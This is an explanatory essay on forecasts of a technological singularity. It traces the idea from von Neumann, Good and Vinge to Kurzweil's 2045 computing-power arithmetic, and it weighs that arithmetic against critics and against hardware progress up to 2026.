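# Timelines for a technological singularity and how industry endorsements of them are received

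## What a technological singularity is, and who first put dates on it

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and progress becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and technology companies have since taken public positions on it. *Anticipating the singularity* (Wood, 2008) reports that Justin Rattner, then chief technology officer of the chipmaker Intel, told a developers' conference in San Francisco on 21 August 2008 that the singularity "might be only a few decades away". In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

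The Intel forecast of "a few decades" can be said to have come true slightly early, after eighteen years, only if both men meant the same event. The term's meaning has been unclear since it was coined, and even the coverage of Altman's remark defined it in more than one way. ABC News described the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) described it as the point where AI-driven progress outruns people's ability to predict or control it. Axios' *The singularity is here, again* defined it as requiring both an AI that improves itself and an AI more powerful than humankind.

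### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no finite value. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, illustrates it with y = 1/x. When x is 0.1, y is 10, and when x is 0.001, y is 1,000. As x approaches zero, y grows without limit. Astrophysicists later applied the word to the centre of a black hole, where density in theory becomes infinite.

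The use of "singularity" for human history goes back to John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, or at least to his friend Stanislaw Ulam's memory of him. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958), a mathematician, recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating" progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, and his sentence does not mention thinking machines. The sentence before it concerns von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science. Later writers have read their own theories into the remark. Kurzweil presents it as von Neumann's own words and takes it to mean that progress is exponential, though progress can accelerate without being exponential. The mathematician and novelist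 Vernor Vinge (1993) was more careful in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, where he wrote that he thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, without any superhuman intellect.

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments). I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, later explained how this could happen, in a passage reproduced by the quotation archive organism.earth. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human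 intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

Good wrote that this conclusion holds only if the machine is "docile enough" to explain to people how to control it. Vinge quotes the condition, but Kurzweil and Wood both end the quotation just before it.

To start the process, a machine only has to surpass people at designing machines, not at everything, as the argument assumes. Wood defines the singularity more narrowly, as the point where computers become better than humans at generating new computers, or AI becomes better than humans at generating new AI, and he notes that the two are not quite the same.

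Good's premises are also too weak to guarantee an intelligence explosion. A machine that designs better than people do can build something that people could not have built, but Good doesn't specify how much better each new machine is than its designer, or how long it takes to arrive. If the first machine-designed successor gains 10 points on some scale of ability, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on, the total gain never reaches 20 points and progress levels off. If every generation instead gains 10 points and takes half as long as the one before, starting with a year, any number of generations fits inside two years. The curve then has a singularity in the mathematician's sense, although the supply of chips and electricity, and the laws of physics, would limit growth long before that point. Good's argument is compatible with either course, so the word "unquestionably" is too strong.

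Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He was more accurate about the design. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he expected the first such machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. He declined to guess about later machines, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

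### Vinge's four routes and his range of years

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, presented his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In it he names four ways in which science might produce an intelligence greater than the human one:

- **Artificial intelligence.** Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- **Networks.** A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman entity.
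- **Human-computer interfaces.** The link between person and computer becomes so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- **Biology.** Researchers find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first of these fits the usual picture of a machine that leaves people behind. Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under "intelligence amplification", and he thought them very likely an easier route to superhumanity than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. The early internet impressed him most, and he wrote that it might bring about the singularity before any other project on his list.

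All the routes except biology depend in large part on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates on hardware's steady improvement. The best-known description of that trend is Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, put the doubling time at one year and expected that pace to last at least a decade, yielding chips of 65,000 components by 1975. He later lengthened the interval to about 24 months, as Wood recounts. Doubling every two years multiplies the count by 32 in a decade and by about 1,000 in two. Moore's law covers only hardware, and Vinge expected the software to involve "lots of false starts", so he did not think self-aware machines would arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

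Vinge wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The "event" is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and he expected its consequences to follow soon after. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar years to avoid a date that depended on when the essay was read. He was less precise in the abstract, where he predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". That period ended in 2023, while the range in the body of the essay is still open.

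Vinge did not derive his range step by step, but he did report what specialists thought. At a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, most participants accepted an estimate that hardware would equal the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every two years, the smaller gap would take about 20 years to close, until around 2012, and the larger about 66, until around 2058. Vinge conceded that if the larger gap was real, "we might never see a Singularity". In that case, he thought, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because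 engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complex chip design.

### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil's book brought the idea to a wide public and changed its meaning. Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that human life is "irreversibly transformed", and he expects it to be a merger of people with their technology. In his account, growth rates stay finite, and the changes will seem like a break in history only to unenhanced people. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) repeats that the word is a metaphor. Kurzweil chose it because people cannot comprehend such a shift at their current level of intelligence, but he added that they will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt.

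Kurzweil gives separate dates for human-level AI and the singularity. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, he calls 2029 "the consistent date I've predicted" for an AI to pass "a valid Turing test", in which a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell the machine from a person. In the same statement he gives 2045 for the singularity, a year he reached by projecting the growth of computing power. AI Impacts' analysis of the forecast, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), finds both dates in his 2005 book, which gives the earlier one as "by the end of the 2020s".

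Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 varies with the occasion. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as claiming that an AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do", a much harder standard than conversing convincingly. According to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, he also accepts 2029 as the date for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions differ so much that a date for it means little unless the speaker defines the term.

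Kurzweil has also changed what he forecasts for 2045, though not the year itself. He used to say that by then people would multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they had created. In the 2024 book, he gives the figure as "millions of times" the computational power that biology provides.

### Three things the word can mean

These authors use "singularity" for three different claims. The first is that machines will exceed human intelligence. The second is that progress will become runaway through what researchers now call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which are then better at developing the next ones. The third is that past some point people can no longer predict what comes next.

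Vinge's essay uses the term in all of these senses. He first describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", then calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", and later applies the term to "the intellectual runaway". These differences mattered little for his purposes because he expected everything to arrive almost at once. He asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the breakthrough.

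However, machines could pass human intelligence without a runaway following. Suppose that in 2030 a company switches on a system that outperforms the best human specialists at every intellectual task, including designing AI. The company uses it to design a successor, but training that successor takes more chips than the world has, new factories need four years to make them, and the result is only slightly better. The next generation takes six years and improves even less. Governments and firms continue to make ten-year plans about as well as before. People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about whether a singularity has happened, because some use the word for the overtaking of human intelligence, which happened in 2030, and others use it for the runaway, which has not happened and may never happen.

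A system that was a better AI engineer than any person could also set off runaway self-improvement while still being worse than people at law, medicine or most other things. Khaleej Times cautions that Altman's remark does not amount to a claim that OpenAI has achieved AGI or built a system that can improve itself without end.

Unpredictability is the hardest of the three to put a date on, because it depends on who is predicting. Kurzweil expects enhanced people to keep up with changes that would baffle everyone else. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", decades before the singularity he was forecasting.

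Much of the gap between Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045 comes from their different uses of the word "singularity". According to the publisher's summary of Kurzweil's 2024 book, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and become "superintelligent" during the 2030s. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field, which is close to what Good called ultraintelligence. Vinge distinguished two kinds. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, while a "strongly superhuman" mind is different in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of sped-up thought. Under either definition, machines surpassing people around 2030 would be the event Vinge was dating. Kurzweil forecasts similar machines at about the same time but reserves the word "singularity"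 for the merger of humans and AI that he expects about fifteen years later.

Part of the gap is a real disagreement about speed. Vinge thought the rest could follow within weeks once greater-than-human intelligence existed, while Kurzweil allows sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity.

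## The case for 2045 from growing computing power, and its critics

Kurzweil bases his date of 2045 on a simple calculation about the price of computing. It estimates how much computation $1,000 will buy, multiplies that by what the world spends, and compares the result with the combined output of human brains. Kurzweil describes the singularity as the point where machines redesign themselves so quickly that people without enhancements cannot follow, but his calculation has no term for this self-redesign.

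### The law of accelerating returns

The price forecast depends on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology improves exponentially, while people picture the future by assuming that today's rate of change will continue. He claimed that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The "returns" include chip speed and value for money. They accelerate because engineers use each generation of a technology to build the next, as when chip designers use existing computers to lay out new processors. Kurzweil also argued that the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

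The law covers a longer period than Moore's law, which describes only chips. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil counts five technologies that kept computing on an exponential path: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each time one neared its limits, another replaced it. He expected the sixth to be molecular computing, built in three dimensions instead of on a flat chip.

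This succession is the strongest part of his case. An engineer who predicted in 1955 that vacuum tubes could not shrink much further would have been right, but computers kept improving anyway. Proof that silicon chips must stop improving would therefore not refute the law. But five technologies provide only four transitions, which is thin evidence that a sixth technology will be ready when the fifth stops improving.

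Kurzweil also counted on advances in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Genetics would let doctors reprogram the body. Nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, would supply the new computers and "nanobots", robots small enough to travel in the bloodstream. Robotics, in which he includes human-level AI, would supply the machine intelligence. None of the three enters directly into the calculation of 2045, but they matter because Kurzweil's singularity is a merger of humans and machines. However capable the machines became, that merger would still require some way to connect brains to computers.

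### The arithmetic, step by step

Kurzweil measures brains in calculations per second. He took estimates from researchers who had modelled one part of the brain, and scaled them up:

- **The retina.** Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that a small piece of the retina detects edges and motion ten million times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That makes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the piece of retina, which gives 7.5 × 10¹³, or roughly 10¹⁴ (a one followed by fourteen zeros).
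- **Hearing.** Lloyd Watts, who built a computer model of the auditory system, put the cost of locating sounds as well as people do at 10¹¹ calculations per second. The auditory cortex holds at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain again comes to about 10¹⁴.
- **The cerebellum.** A simulation of 10,000 neurons at the University of Texas needed 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ per neuron. Multiplied by 10¹¹ neurons, that is 10¹⁵.

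These figures lie within a factor of about ten of each other, and Kurzweil raised the highest tenfold to be conservative. Their agreement is limited evidence that they are accurate, because all three depend on the assumption that the rest of the brain works much like the part that had been modeled. Researchers best understood the parts that handle sight and hearing.

From there the derivation runs as follows:

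1. One brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second.
2. Ten billion (10¹⁰) brains perform 10²⁶. The world had about 6.5 billion people in 2005, so Kurzweil is rounding up.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy hardware that also performs 10²⁶.
4. The world will spend at least $10¹² a year on computing, up from $10¹¹ in 2005. That is 10⁹ purchases of $1,000 each.
5. One year's new hardware will therefore perform 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times as many as all human brains together.

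The multiplication is correct, and AI Impacts reconstructs the same chain of steps from the book. But the third step is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's other figures. He expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. To reach 10²⁶ by 2045, that figure would have to double 30 times in about 13 years, or once every five months. He also writes in the book that price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, doubles every year. At that pace, 30 doublings would take until the early 2060s.

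Kurzweil also gives a more favourable figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰, for a buyer who uses chips specialised for one kind of task and borrows idle computers over the internet. From there, price-performance has to double only 20 times, about once every eight months. The 2045 date therefore depends on both the favourable starting point and a doubling time well under a year. In the same chapter he dates the same milestone more loosely, writing that $1,000 of computing will exceed all human brains "by 2050".

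### How far a wrong brain estimate moves the date

Critics often dispute the estimate of a single brain's computing power. Steven Rose, a neurobiologist at the Open University, did so in *The Singularity*, a 2008 special report by IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers. He suspected that the brain also computes through genetic, hormonal and other processes, at scales above and below the individual neuron, and that its total power could be many orders of magnitude greater than singularity advocates assume.

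Kurzweil argued that even a large underestimate of the brain's computing needs would delay the singularity only briefly. If computing power doubles every T years and the brain needs k times more of it than he thought, the delay is T × log₂ k years, where log₂ k is the number of doublings in a factor of k. A thousandfold error adds only ten doublings, which he put at about eight years, moving the singularity from 2045 to 2053. An error of that size is realistic to consider, since his own estimate for simulating the brain neuron by neuron is 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

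| Brain needs more computing by a factor of | Doublings | Kurzweil's delay | Delay if computing doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | about 8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 million | 20 | about 15 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 1 billion | 30 | about 21 years | 30 years | 60 years |

In Kurzweil's column, the first factor of a thousand takes eight years, the second seven and the third six, because he assumes that the doublings speed up. The last column uses the pace of Moore's law. The reply to Rose works well as long as computing per dollar keeps improving, and the forecast depends completely on that improvement. If it stopped altogether, a thousandfold error would delay the date permanently.

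Kurzweil places the singularity in 2045, when he expects a year's new hardware to be a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the singularity should arrive at that point and suggests that the billion makes more sense as an upper bound. By Kurzweil's own figures, a year's new hardware will match all human brains in the early 2030s, more than a decade earlier. He says this will not be the singularity because it will not yet be a "profound expansion of our intelligence".

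AI Impacts also notes that the calculation counts the hardware produced in a year, not all the hardware in use. The difference is small if computers last only a few years. A more serious problem is that machines can have some advantages over people, such as greater accuracy and not getting tired, without being better overall.

Kurzweil's 2024 forecast kept the year 2045 but lowered the multiple from a billionfold to a millionfold. By the rule he applied in 2005, a target a thousand times lower should arrive about eight years sooner. If the two multiples measure the same thing, keeping 2045 amounts to conceding that progress is about eight years behind schedule. They may not, since the earlier calculation counted hardware and the later claim concerns what people will be able to do with it.

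### Where the software was supposed to come from

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil calls fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for machine intelligence and says the software is even more critical. He expected $1,000 to buy hardware with the capacity of one human brain by around 2020, and the software to take about a decade longer.

The software would come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out its methods from its structure. Kurzweil reported that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, that databases of scans and models were growing about as fast, and that working models followed soon after the data. Watts's model of hearing, for example, could already locate and identify sounds in real time. Later, nanobots would scan the brain from inside. Engineers would only need to extract the method each region uses, without copying every connection.

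Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this in 2011. They argued that research into a natural system as intricate as the brain meets a "complexity brake", because the more scientists learn, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, so progress in understanding slows even as instruments improve. They expected the software to arrive long after the hardware and thought 2045 was far too early.

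Kurzweil replied that they had mistaken the complexity of the finished brain for the complexity of its design. His book had already stated that the human genome holds about 800 million bytes, most of them redundant, and compresses to between 30 and 100 million. Only about half of that describes the brain. The genome specifies the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the growing brain repeats it billions of times.

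That is a good answer to the claim that the brain is too complicated for anyone to understand, but a weaker one to Allen and Greaves, who were arguing about speed, because a short design can still take a very long time to discover. Kurzweil himself estimates that as a brain interacts with the world, it becomes about a billion times more complex than the genome, so the genome describes something that can learn but contains little information about what an adult knows.

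Kurzweil's evidence for rapid progress in understanding the brain also mostly concerns instruments and data. Databases can double every year while theories of the brain barely change. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never estimates how many years "fast" progress in software would take or compares it with progress in hardware, so his argument gives no reason to think the two will be ready together. It considers how fast understanding of the brain is advancing a key disagreement between Kurzweil and other commentators, including Allen, and says that settling it would require better measures of progress in neuroscience.

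Many neuroscientists sided with the critics. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed several for *The Consciousness Conundrum*, his article in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report, and observed that singularity enthusiasts tend to be computer specialists. Eric Kandel of Columbia University told him that "no one has the foggiest notion" how a brain produces a conscious mind. Wolf Singer of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research thought the brain probably used many codes, and called an imminent singularity science fiction.

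Their testimony is evidence against uploading a person's mind into a computer, which requires the details of an individual brain. It is weaker evidence against superhuman AI, because a machine might solve problems better than people without being conscious or using any of the brain's codes. Horgan estimates that the brain has a quadrillion connections, each handling ten signals a second. That gives 10¹⁶ operations per second, the same figure Kurzweil used.

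Another objection applies even if the software is ready on time. Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) tentatively suggests that most problems may eventually resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvements in performance require exponential growth in computation. If each extra day of reliable forecast took ten times as much computing as the last, a thousandfold improvement in computers would add three days, which is useful but not transformative. If most problems do become like this, Kurzweil's billionfold growth in hardware could produce quite ordinary growth in what the hardware achieves.

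### Has progress accelerated, and can it continue?

Under Kurzweil's law, technology has been speeding up and will continue to do so. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt Technical University, rejected both claims in the special report. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) compared his life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% over those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought the inventions of his lifetime had made a far smaller difference, with computing and reproductive medicine as the main exceptions.

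Readers replied with long lists of things he had left out, from pacemakers to the web. The exchange doesn't settle much, since each side chose which inventions to count and how much weight to give them. It does show that "technology as a whole" has no agreed unit of measurement comparable to computation per dollar. Kurzweil can defend his law fairly well for computing, but extending it to medicine, or to the pace of human life in general, requires a different kind of evidence from a chart of computer prices.

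One reader argued that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for the singularity. In this reader's view, the singularity depends on whether people can assemble enough processing power to create an AI that improves itself, a question Nordmann's article hardly addressed.

Nordmann argued that Moore's law had worked partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to stay on schedule. He said singularity advocates extended this partly self-fulfilling trend indefinitely and applied it to fields where nobody was following such a plan. For example, devices that transmit signals from the brain to a computer managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006, and enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 they would match the speed of speech. Extending the same two measurements exponentially gives more than a million bits a minute by 2020. Nordmann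 objected that the real constraint was the great concentration a user needed to send each bit. To remove it, researchers would have to know far more about how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain, and faster electronics would not give them that knowledge.

Kurzweil agrees that exponential growth eventually meets limits, as when rabbits spread through Australia until the land can support no more. He argues that the limits for computing are very far off. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated that the laws of physics allow a one-kilogram computer to perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Kurzweil thinks 10⁴² is possible without generating much heat, which is 10¹⁶ times the 10²⁶ he needs.

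That rebuts the claim that physics forbids Kurzweil's forecast, but making a computer that people can buy would still take a good deal of engineering. Lloyd's limit assumes a computer that converts its entire mass into energy, which Kurzweil admits is "essentially what happens in a thermonuclear explosion". Nordmann was worried about what manufacturers could achieve in the coming decades at a price people would pay, which Lloyd's calculation doesn't address.

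Vinge, who also wrote for the special report, conceded to Nordmann that using trends for outright forecasting "is asking for embarrassment", but thought that the growth of computer hardware at least made a singularity possible. He added that Moore's law would continue only while there was demand for better hardware, and that there would be demand only if programmers kept finding good uses for it.

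### The trouble with very small machines

The sixth technology on Kurzweil's list was the only one that did not yet exist. He drew on a design for a computer made of tiny sliding rods by Eric Drexler, an engineer who had popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s. According to Kurzweil, a cubic centimetre of it would perform 10²¹ calculations per second, enough for 100,000 human brains.

Richard Jones, a British physicist, answered in the special report with an article, "Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture". He objected that gears and rods behave differently at the scale of molecules than they do in a workshop. Heat makes molecules jostle constantly, so small parts shake and collide. Surfaces stick to one another, and friction that hardly matters in a car engine can stop a machine a few hundred atoms wide. The warm, wet inside of the human body is an especially bad place for such a device.

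Defenders of molecular machines reply that living cells are full of them. Every cell assembles proteins one building block at a time, so machinery on this scale is possible. Jones accepted the example but argued that a cell's machines are soft and use the jostling and stickiness that would wreck a hard mechanism. A working nanobot may therefore have to be more like a bacterium than a tiny robot, and Kurzweil's estimates for Drexler's rods would be of little use in predicting its performance.

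In 2005, Moore made a related point about computers. He said there was "a difference between making a small machine and connecting them by the billion", and he did not expect nanotechnology to replace electronics in the foreseeable future.

These objections weaken the prediction that humans will merge with machines more than the prediction that AI will keep improving. Ordinary chips might continue to improve, and AI with them, even if nobody ever built a nanobot. In his book, Kurzweil predicted that people would "routinely" have nanobots in their bloodstream in the 2020s, keeping them healthy and improving their minds. As of 2026, no such device is in ordinary medical use. The publisher's summary of his 2024 book places dramatic new interventions in the body in the 2030s.

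### What the technologists told IEEE Spectrum

According to the notice in Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008), the debate about the singularity was "too rarely a real argument" and too fixated on avoiding death. The special report's editors wanted a better argument, so they commissioned articles and asked prominent scientists and technologists for their views, which varied widely.

| Respondent | Known for | View of the singularity in 2008 |
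|---|---|---|
| Gordon Moore | Co-founder of Intel | Sceptical; unlikely "at least for a long time" |
| T. J. Rodgers | Founder and head of Cypress Semiconductor | Does not believe in technological singularities |
| Steven Pinker | Psychologist at Harvard | "Not the slightest reason" to expect one |
| Jeff Hawkins | Founder of Palm Computing and Numenta | Machines will surpass people, but runaway growth will never happen |
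| Douglas Hofstadter | Cognitive scientist at Indiana University | Possible someday, doubtful in the next couple of centuries |
| Gordon Bell | Computer designer at Microsoft Research | Basically supports the idea, but has trouble seeing the transitions |
| John Casti | Builder of computer models of complex systems | Scientifically sound; only the timing is in doubt |
| Jim Fruchterman | Founder of the non-profit technology company Benetech | Plausible as a major shift in the rate of change |
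| Esther Dyson | Technology investor | More interested in a singularity that comes from biology |

Rodgers compared singularities to extraterrestrial life, saying that if they were there, "we would have seen it by now." This argument is weak because nobody claims that a singularity has already occurred on Earth, and the same reasoning would have ruled out the first aeroplane. He also said that people would become exponentially smarter, a view fairly close to Kurzweil's.

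Pinker's reasoning was better. He pointed out that being able to picture a future is no evidence for it, and recalled the domed cities and nuclear-powered cars he was promised as a child. He added, "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." This is the software objection again, and it is a sound reply to anyone who predicts the date from hardware trends alone. But Pinker overlooks Kurzweil's theory, right or wrong, about where the software would come from.

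Hawkins objected to the prospect of runaway growth in intelligence, not to superior machines. He argued that exponential growth uses up resources exponentially, and that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, which take time however good the designer is. Hofstadter accepted that the singularity might happen but disagreed by centuries about when. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a reply to Kurzweil's book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly allowed that people might build molecular nanobots and superintelligent AI within a century, but thought this less likely than enthusiasts supposed.

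Moore's answer attracts the most attention because the argument seems to depend on his law. Markoff (2016) writes in the New York Times that the notion of the singularity "is predicated on Moore's Law". When Moore himself doubts the conclusion, people naturally infer that the reasoning is flawed.

Moore's reputation supports that conclusion more than his words do. "I don't know why I feel that way," he said, in a comment that Future Timeline's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023)* (2023) also reproduces. He then said that people can use their fingers and the rest of their bodies as well as their intellect, and that he did not see how machines would close that gap, even machines "intellectually more capable than humans". He did not mention transistors, and he was willing to imagine machines that surpassed people intellectually, which many writers would already call the singularity.

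Moore's statements about chips bear more directly on the 2045 date. In *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore*, an interview for the law's fortieth anniversary in 2005, he said that exponential growth cannot continue forever, that transistors were approaching the size of atoms, and that the industry had "another 10 to 20 years". Two years later he expected a real limit in ten to fifteen years, according to Fortune's *Moira Gunn interviews Gordon Moore at Intel Developer Forum* (2007). The two estimates put the end between 2015 and 2025, at least two decades before Kurzweil's singularity. Moore also never claimed to have found a law of nature. He told Courtland (2015), in *The Law That's Not a Law*, that when he wrote his 1965 article he thought he "was just showing a local trend".

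Kurzweil answers everyone who predicts the end of silicon by arguing that chips are only the fifth computing technology and that a sixth will follow. Moore was an authority on chips, and his doubts about a sixth technology were informed, but he could not know whether they were right.

### Where the forecast stands in 2026

Moore was roughly right about chips. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT, judged that Moore's law was finished after "a solid fifty year run", which puts its end around 2015. In *The End of Moore's Law*, he saw this as partly good news, because the end of a long trend creates opportunities for other ideas. Chips are still improving, but making transistors smaller now accounts for less of the improvement. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, put 80 billion transistors on a single piece of silicon in its H100 of 2022. Its B200 of 2024 has 208 billion, split evenly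 between two joined pieces. That is a gain of 30% per piece in two years, compared with the 100% that Moore's law would have given.

Kurzweil anticipated part of this. In his 2005 book, he noted that Intel's fastest processors were running too hot and that the company was switching to several processors on one chip. He also expected specialised chips to far outperform general-purpose ones on repetitive work. Today's AI runs on chips of roughly that kind, which do enormous numbers of simple multiplications in parallel.

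He forecast that a $1,000 personal computer would reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025. In January of that year, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 5090, a $1,999 graphics card rated at about 105 trillion standard (32-bit) calculations per second. That is about 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000, or about 1/200 of the forecast. AI programs can use much less precise arithmetic, and for the least precise kind Nvidia quotes about 3,350 trillion operations per second. Per $1,000, that is about one-sixth of the forecast.

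Nobody knows enough about what a neuron does to say which measure is fairer, but by either one computing power has grown too slowly for 2045. Kurzweil credited the personal computers of 2005 with somewhat more than 10⁹ calculations per second. Growth from there to the card's standard speed means a doubling about every 15 months, and at that rate $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in the late 2070s. The card's speed at lower precision implies a doubling about every year and a date near 2060. Both extrapolations are generous because they leave out the cost of the rest of the computer, and the second also counts lower precision as progress. Kurzweil could answer that the doublings will speed up, as his law predicts, but they would have to start speeding up soon.

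Progress in software has supported Kurzweil's forecast better than progress in hardware, though it came from a method he did not put first. Companies such as OpenAI train large artificial neural networks, which are programs that contain billions of adjustable numbers, by showing them huge quantities of text and images and repeatedly changing the numbers to reduce errors. The networks are loosely inspired by neurons, but nobody copied their wiring from brain scans. Allen and Greaves may have been right that neuroscience advances slowly, but this did not hold AI back.

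Kurzweil knew of this method too, and describes in the 2005 book how one of his companies taught a computer to recognise speech by exposing it to thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its mistakes. But he treated such learning as one technique among several and called the brain the "most compelling" source of the software. His case would have been stronger if he had made training central, because training turns computing power into ability without anyone first having to understand how the brain produces that ability.

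Some of the doubts raised in 2008 now look weaker as a result. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed in the special report that a conscious machine should be able to look at a picture and describe it concisely, and wrote that no program came close. Chatbots now do this routinely, although few people take it as proof of consciousness. Brooks listed four abilities that any true AGI would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought a machine with all four might take ten years or a hundred. Current systems easily handle a four-year-old's language but still struggle to match a six-year-old's dexterity, which is close to Moore's point about fingers.

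The way AI models are trained also weakens the link between the price of computing and the date of a singularity. Kurzweil tracked how much computing power $1,000 would buy because he imagined intelligence spreading through cheap machines that anyone could own. A company that trains a leading AI model spends many thousands of times that on a single system. It can increase its computing power much faster than prices fall by buying more chips, as long as investors will pay for them, so slow progress in price-performance does not by itself show that superhuman AI will be late. But a budget cannot keep doubling every year for two decades, and once that growth stops, developers will again depend on cheaper computation or better training methods.

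## Singularity researchers who expect the event but distrust the dates

Some of the people who took the singularity most seriously gave little weight to Kurzweil's curves. Several of them worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit in California that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. Others, such as the economist Robin Hanson, argued with the institute for years. Both sides thought that machines would probably come to do most of what human minds can do and that this would change the world enormously, but they disagreed about how fast it would happen, who would control it and whether it was dangerous.

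### Three schools of thought

In a 2007 essay for MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, complained that people were mixing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted the ideas into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so people who judge by their own past expect too little change | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
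| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind could predict what they will do | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds will use their intelligence to create even smarter ones | The feedback runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky thought the core claims were logically distinct but supported one another, while the strong claims tended to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is forecasting a world that would be unpredictable if the strong event-horizon claim were true. They also assume that engineering will keep its old pace after machines take it over, even though the machines may think at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

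Only the strong version of accelerating change produces a date, so a person can give up Kurzweil's date of 2045 and still expect an intelligence explosion. For the same reason, the end of Moore's law does not refute Good's argument for one.

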